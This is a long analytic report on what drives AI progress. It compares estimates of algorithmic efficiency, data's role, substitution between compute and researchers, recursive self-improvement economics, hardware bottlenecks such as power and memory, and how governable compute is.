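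Ho and colleagues avoided relying on one target by fitting their formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which other writers usually round to 3.

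This is now a historical estimate, since it stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. It is also statistically weak because compute budgets and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at a given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, describes this argument in the Epoch AI article and accepts that it may be a devastating criticism.

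*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate and addresses a different problem, which is that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) become too easy within a year or two. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

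The next step is to relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so producing one year's gain in b with compute instead would have taken about 6 times as much compute.

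These results all depend on k, which is estimated from only twelve models, four in each of three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two families imply that efficiency improves by factors of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year, which would put compute's share in the attribution example between 100% and 29%.

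Checking the central estimate against the measured progress of leading models is close to circular, because b is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain. Fivefold growth in compute should add 0.168 × 1.61, or 0.27 units of capability a year, and algorithms add 0.30. The total is 0.57, and leading models have gained about 0.55.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after somebody first achieves it, not how much algorithmic advances improve the best models. Developers catching up know that the goal is achievable, may know how others achieved it, and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match.

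The researcher took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and their average scores on ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The weighted average of the slopes was a 57-fold efficiency gain per year, and the median was 16-fold. Individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year, which a critic in the comments on the full post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimated a 20-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

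The post compares Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it is a reasoning model that generates many more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so higher inference costs offset some of the saving in training compute. That matters a lot to a company serving millions of users, but the researcher thinks it matters little for catastrophic risk, because someone planning serious harm could afford even a costly answer.

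The critic also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Still, the two had fairly close forecasts for the following year. The researcher expected the compute needed to reach a given score to fall 20-fold, and the critic's forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a good idea saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with their older equivalents and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, an earlier network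 design, to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

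Another gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Developers had followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that favoured larger models over more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Everything else contributes a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

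The extrapolation is bold because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusion concerns models about 100,000 times larger. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap. The finding that gains depend on scale looks more reliable than the figure of 352.

It also creates a problem for the idea of a yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, with no new inventions after the first year. All of them use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. They calculate that the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, even though the models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

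### Why the estimates differ

In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike his 2024 estimate, it includes post-training. The table shows what each estimate would imply if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
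| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 62% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | mostly pre-training, up to 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 47% |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | all training, recent years | 10× (2–50×) | 41% |
| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 28–37% |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Post-training has become far more important since 2023, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the step to early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on some benchmarks. The main 2025 estimate excludes models known to have learned from larger ones, while MIRI's researcher includes them, arguing that developers who are catching up do train that way. The bottom row shouldn't go into the attribution formula, because it describes followers and the formula is about the frontier. It is the right row for estimating how soon a small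 company could afford to build today's best model.

Several sources agree that algorithms become 3 or 4 times more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three such estimates: the 2024 estimate, a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 from a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues. But that study measured the falling price of running models, so it only weakly supports a claim about training them. An efficiency gain of several times a year seems likely, but the evidence is too imprecise to show whether compute or algorithms now contribute more.

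### Where data goes in the accounts

This accounting treats data, one of the three inputs in the AI triad, as part of compute. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so extra tokens are counted as extra compute. Bengio and colleagues give growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for datasets and 5-fold a year for training compute. If both figures describe the same models, extra data makes up 57% of the growth in compute, measured logarithmically.

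Better data lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, so it gets counted as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they couldn't separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that this makes the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. The Epoch AI article describes the argument as persuasive because the algorithms themselves have changed too little to explain the measured gains. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, should be around a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different.

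Patel and Han tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The earliest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality. In the largest runs, of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

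This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it covers models far smaller than today's leading ones. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. A frontier model needs so much text that a developer who filters heavily must train on the same pages dozens of times, which worsens the results. They also think their method undervalues better recipes. Many of these recipes made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, but that saves no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway.

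The measured value of data also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that added scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the simpler Reddit-based dataset. The test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in English, so training on patents helped little. Analysts can compare two training runs in FLOP whatever the models are for, but no such unit exists for the usefulness of data.

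Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, makes each input's contribution even harder to measure. A related technique is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT while using 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training will report a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But somebody had to train BERT first, and training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. The 33-fold figure is accurate for a company that can use someone else's large model, but it overstates the gain for the field as a whole.

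Reinforcement-learning environments fit even less well. These are practice tasks, such as a faulty program to repair, with an automatic check that rewards a model for succeeding. The Epoch AI article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. An environment's value depends on how well its tasks teach skills that carry over to real work, which a token count doesn't measure. Too little information about post-training compute is public to estimate a trend. Patel and Han, who studied only pre-training, say that much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job. If so, "data" would be a separate input for each occupation.

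### Asking researchers directly

One way around these problems is to ask people who work in the field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked participants to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

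Participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. But they expected a substantial loss from halving any input, and their answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues conclude that the results are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also doubt that everyone understood the question, because surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%, and an answer of 100% would mean, for example, that half the funding would have produced no progress at all.

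The comparison also involved changes of different sizes. Participants had to imagine computing prices falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If prices fell 32-fold over the decade, as they would under Moore's Law, this meant imagining a fall of only 5.7-fold, which would have left computing 5.7 times as expensive as it really was. For funding, they had to imagine a cut by half. It is therefore unsurprising that the larger change, in computing costs, was judged to matter more.

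Halving an input also makes surprisingly little difference in growth accounting. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, having half as much throughout would put the field about three months behind. Participants who expected a large loss may have been imagining slower growth in compute rather than a lower level of it. They may also have thought, probably correctly, that the inputs depend on one another.

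### What happens when the inputs interact

Some improvements overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their individual experiments, they got 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Patel and Han's separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the yearly rate they report for both together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, an analyst who multiplies the separate gains to estimate compute saved would claim far more progress than took place.

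Some algorithmic improvements are worth more when combined with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, while one who kept up with the frontier would have gained 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 37% of the larger gain was available without more compute. The rest required both better algorithms and more compute, and growth accounting provides no basis for crediting it to either one. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, compute accounts for 66% of total progress when the shared part is credited to algorithms and 87% when it is credited to compute.

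Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The Epoch AI article cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A developer has to run the large test to find out which ones work. Other ideas work only at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a researcher limited to models of that size might have dropped the idea. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper. That is hard to prove, but the attribution formula assumes the opposite, because it counts the compute in the final training run and leaves out the experiments.

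An input's share of AI progress may change from one period to the next. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithms had been contributing less relative to compute among leading models. The *Rosetta Stone* paper then found that capabilities began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. By the time of the Epoch AI article, capabilities had risen for a year without much growth in training compute. Someone who planned in 2023 around compute's 58% share would have expected much less progress in a year when training compute grew so little.

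Even when measured correctly, an input's share of past progress is an average, while a funder or government has to decide what to add next. Compute could account for most of the progress since 2014, yet buying more chips could be a poor use of the next billion dollars if developers already had more than they could power. How much more of one input would help depends on how easily it can replace the others, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

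## Finding bottlenecks and substitutes

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips but has electricity for only 60,000. Another chip would add no computing power, however much chips have contributed in the past, while another megawatt would let the developer run some of its idle chips. In this example, chips and electricity can't replace each other at all. In most cases, one input can partly replace another, and an analyst needs a way to measure how much.

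### One formula, three elasticities

Economists often use a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on compute (K) and research labour (L), output is:

Y = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer raises the ratio of compute to labour when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

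Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1, and raising compute tenfold increases output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives the other cases.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10× compute | Output with 100× compute | Output with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.43 |

At an elasticity of 0.5 the inputs are complements. Even unlimited compute could only double output, and a tenfold increase achieves most of that gain. After the tenfold increase, another 1% of compute adds 0.09% to output and another 1% of labour adds 0.91%, so a strategist rich in compute should hire researchers. Restricting only one of the inputs is enough to slow down a rival.

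At an elasticity of 1, another 1% of compute always adds 0.5% to output, however much compute there is already. Output has no ceiling, and it makes sense to buy whichever input is cheaper to increase by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, the inputs are substitutes. A strategist can build on whichever input is plentiful, and a rival that loses all its compute still keeps a quarter of its output, so restrictions are not very effective.

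Small changes from the starting point have about the same effect in all three cases, because 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5% whatever the elasticity. An analyst therefore can't use the records of a company whose mix of inputs has barely changed to tell the cases apart.

### When AI is an input to AI research

AI systems now do part of AI research, so the output of one round becomes an input to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. It starts from a standard economic model in which researchers improve a technology, and past improvements affect how hard the next one is to find. In farming and semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

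The next version adds AI capabilities. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raised capabilities by 2%, and a 1% increase in capabilities raised the rate of discovery by 0.3%, the loop would have a strength of 0.6. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If that were 0.3, the total would be 0.9. If the total is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in human labour or computing hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

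A further version adds the inputs that could run short: experimental compute to test new ideas, inference compute to run the AI systems that do the research, and data to make the models capable. The condition for acceleration stays the same, but a shortage can weaken a link in the loop. If models become much better at proposing experiments while the compute to run those experiments stays fixed, each further gain in capability speeds up discovery by less. Slower loops also run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data and may relieve the shortage.

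AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, as in the first row of the table, and the unchanged process now makes up 91% of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth in such cases to speed up and then stall. They also point out that some improvements have low limits. For example, if chips run at 50% efficiency, better low-level code can at most double their output.

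They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a common scale using the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which implies that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Efficiency has to rise by about 15% to add one point to the ECI, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

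The best available evidence suggests that each additional point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because the staff were judging themselves. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

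That conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% and the reported gain exceeds it. But the threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than threefold, because each unit of effort would have achieved less. It may have, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest point may have been worth more than the first.

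### Can researchers stand in for compute?

Much of the disagreement about a runaway acceleration in AI progress stems from different views of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Millions of AI systems doing research could make rapid progress on existing hardware if better thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

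Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The companies used more compute per employee, and the size of this response gave an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

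They then redefined the input as experiments close to the size of a company's biggest training runs, since results from a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. Those runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of a single calculation fell. The companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, so they probably had no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

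The same behaviour thus supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need calculations or large experiments. We can't tell which they need from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

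Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) approaches the question by asking how fast AI software could possibly improve with today's compute and unlimited researchers. If the inputs have equal weight, each elasticity below 1 implies a top speed:

| Elasticity | Top speed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
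| 1 or more | no limit |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, it would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Forethought considers any cap below ten times implausible, since unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every piece of code. Factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Manufacturing studies also observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of only about two, so they are a weak guide to a case in which it changes by a factor of thousands. Forethought guesses that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

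The paper also responds to the idea that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, although the number of researchers grew at the same time and may have made up for some of the loss.

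The top speeds are uncertain because they depend on how much weight the formula gives compute relative to labour. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the note, imagines a world where one slow researcher called Bob has all of today's compute. Bob could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would never get far beyond his own pace. The mistake is to assume that compute and labour have equal weight at any starting point. At an elasticity of 0.83, the cap is 32 times the starting pace if compute's weight is a half, about 8 times if it is two-thirds, and 243 times if it is a third.

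In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give two-thirds as their central estimate of compute's share of research input. They inferred it from spending, since a company that buys its inputs sensibly should spend most on those that matter most at the margin. They also estimated how much software improves when research effort doubles, and in three fields got figures above 1, the threshold for an explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite those figures as evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent one, though they call the evidence on compute mixed. But Ho and Whitfill also show that if compute stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 1, only labour, the other third of the input, can grow. The figures then shrink by a factor of three, and all of them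 fall below the threshold.

Newer evidence shows that good judgement can save compute on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight machine-learning tasks. A separate AI system wrote the code for everyone, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human result with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this saving has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

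So judgement does replace some compute. But the tasks had quick feedback, and a method that performs best after 40 hours on one chip might fail in a run on 100,000. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and checking whether their discoveries still work at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

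### Limits on the machines

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and communication delays between chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, that is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, and power and chips were the biggest obstacles. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, such a run would come earlier, around the end of 2028.

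Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI expected developers to find the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

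The largest sites would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year to go from one gigawatt today to nine by mid-2030, which is slower than their yearly doubling in recent years. The difficulty is construction time. Meta's Hyperion site, planned for over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so a company that wants nine gigawatts in one place by 2030 should already have started. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Electricity hasn't yet stopped training runs from growing, but it is the hardest limit for a developer to remove at short notice.

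Chip output is still growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, though some suppliers' output is growing much faster than average. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom rose 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and new supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new supply doubles every year. If that share were 3% today, it would be nearly 100% in five years.

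Money also limits how many more chips can be built, though it wasn't among the four limits in the 2024 study. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so increasing the total supply of computing power fivefold each year would require spending to rise about 3.4-fold each year. After three years, annual spending would be $38 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. Growth in training compute will have to slow before then unless the largest runs keep taking computing power from other uses.

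Data is scarcer than in 2024, but developers have found a partial replacement for it. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around 2029. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that models could overcome the shortage by training on data from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. This already works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so machine-made data is a poorer substitute. Whether data is a bottleneck after 2028 will therefore depend on which skills developers want their models to have.

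Communication delay limits training because the chips must exchange their results and update the model after each batch of examples before they can start the next. Adding chips speeds up the calculation but leaves a minimum delay in every exchange, so beyond some size the extra chips mostly wait. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) expects problems for runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and an absolute "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. The lower figure is a tenth of the run that the earlier study found feasible by 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, developers would reach that lower figure in 2027. Epoch AI notes that much larger batches might avoid the problem because training would need fewer exchanges.

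### Testing whether memory is the bottleneck

Signs of a shortage include rising prices, long waits, other equipment standing idle, and engineers redesigning products to use less of the scarce part. High-bandwidth memory is a good case for testing these signs.

Analysts look at price first, but spending data alone can't show whether prices have risen. Memory makes up 63% of spending on AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the mix of parts in each chip stayed the same, memory must have become 57% more expensive relative to the other parts, which would be a sign of shortage. But the share would have risen just as much if prices had stayed the same and designers had put 57% more memory in each chip relative to everything else. To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs quantities as well as spending. Epoch AI estimates one such quantity, the total memory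 bandwidth shipped, by multiplying the number of chips of each type sold by that type's bandwidth. The estimate is uncertain for Nvidia because its accounts combine the H100 and H200, which have different memory.

Waiting times give clearer evidence of a bottleneck. The press article *Silicon ceiling* reports that all three big producers say most of their supply for 2026 is sold out. Customers have also offered to finance new production lines, which they probably wouldn't do if the wait were only a few weeks.

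The evidence on idle equipment is weaker. If memory limits chip production, there should be unused packaging capacity or finished logic dies in storage. Companies seldom publish these figures, so analysts often look at rental prices instead. *Silicon ceiling* reports that the rental price of an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by around 30% in the months after November 2025 because customers who couldn't get newer models settled for old ones. This shows that working AI computers are scarce, but a lack of electricity would also raise rental prices, since a rented chip comes with power already connected. Chips in warehouses waiting for a grid connection would suggest that electricity is the bottleneck, while empty data-centre halls with power would suggest a shortage of chips or their components.

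Engineers are also finding ways to use less memory, a sign that it is expensive or scarce. In March 2026 Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that raised hopes of easing the shortage. It is a form of quantisation, which means storing the numbers in a model's working memory with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the space those numbers take by three-quarters.

Together, the long waits and the redesign are strong evidence that memory was limiting chip production in 2026, while the change in spending is only consistent with that explanation. More memory would increase chip production proportionally only until another input ran short. Suppose there is enough memory for 10 million chips, packaging capacity for 11 million and logic dies for 15 million. Adding 10% more memory would yield 10% more chips, but adding 30% would yield the same 10%, because packaging would have become the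 bottleneck. If a subsidy for memory plants produced that 30% increase, most of the new memory would go unused without a subsidy for packaging as well.

### Temporary shortages and redesign

Even a shortage this severe may not last. A sold-out order book for 2026 is good evidence about 2026, but a foundation that plans until 2031 also needs to know how long new capacity takes to build. Large data centres used to go up quickly, and xAI completed its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI gives one to two years as more typical, and one to three years for sites above a gigawatt. If new capacity can arrive within a year, a high price is mostly a signal for producers to expand, but if it takes five years, the shortage can last through several generations of models.

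Easing one shortage can also expose another. In a teaching model from Stanford, the bottleneck shifts to energy when students make chip production grow faster. If they make energy supply grow faster instead, the bottleneck shifts to memory. The model treats these inputs as independent, but more chips need more electricity, so in practice the bottleneck would shift from chips to energy sooner than in the model.

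The other common error is to treat today's design as fixed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. A forecast of the number of agents based only on chip production would have been much too low within a year. Decentralised training could similarly ease the electricity constraint, because nine one-gigawatt sites are easier to find than one nine-gigawatt site.

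Economists usually find higher elasticities of substitution over long periods than over short ones, because production methods take time to change. A factory with too few machines can't do much about it this year, but over a decade it can adopt a process that needs fewer. Forethought suggests that AI researchers who think very quickly could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That may be true of software, but they would still have to wait for a memory chip plant to be built.

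Redesign can also increase demand for the scarce part. If quantisation lets a chip serve four times as many users, AI services become cheaper and companies may want more chips than before, each with its full stack of memory. A new compression method is therefore a reason to recheck the memory shortage, but not to assume it has ended. If memory prices then fall while finished chips sit in storage for lack of power, the bottleneck has moved to electricity.

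## Judging who can control an input

A bottleneck can hold a developer back without giving anyone power over that developer. If a data centre in Texas is short of electricity, American officials can speed up its grid connection or refuse it, while a foreign government has little influence. The same site's chips depend on a Dutch machine maker and a Taiwanese factory, so several governments have some power over their supply. An analyst who has found a bottleneck still has to work out who could withhold the input, from whom, and whether the refusal would stay effective.

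### Four properties of a controllable input

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms, for four reasons. Compute is detectable (outsiders can find it), excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), and quantifiable (people can measure how much of it somebody has). Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies performing the critical steps.

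An analyst can check detectability by estimating what share of an input an outsider could locate. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, so it is hard to hide in an office block. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a project that maps large sites, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Epoch AI has no powers of inspection, so a government should be able to locate more. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But finding a data centre is easier than learning what its computers do, because most large data centres run ordinary software. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a determined owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility.

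To check excludability, an analyst identifies who could refuse access to an input and asks whether the user could get it elsewhere. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network, and a chip busy with one customer's work can't do another's. Files are harder to control, because someone who has downloaded a dataset keeps their copy even if the original is deleted.

Most AI developers rent their chips, which gives cloud companies a good deal of control. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government with authority over those five could require the ones that rent out chips to check who their large customers are. A company that sells chips has less control over them after the sale. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically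 renewed a digital licence, but warn that hackers could use the same mechanism to shut down computers.

An input is quantifiable if two people who count it independently get roughly the same answer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but they are still accurate enough to tell a country with a million chips from one with ten million. Nobody can measure talent that well, since citation counts differ between fields and favour older researchers.

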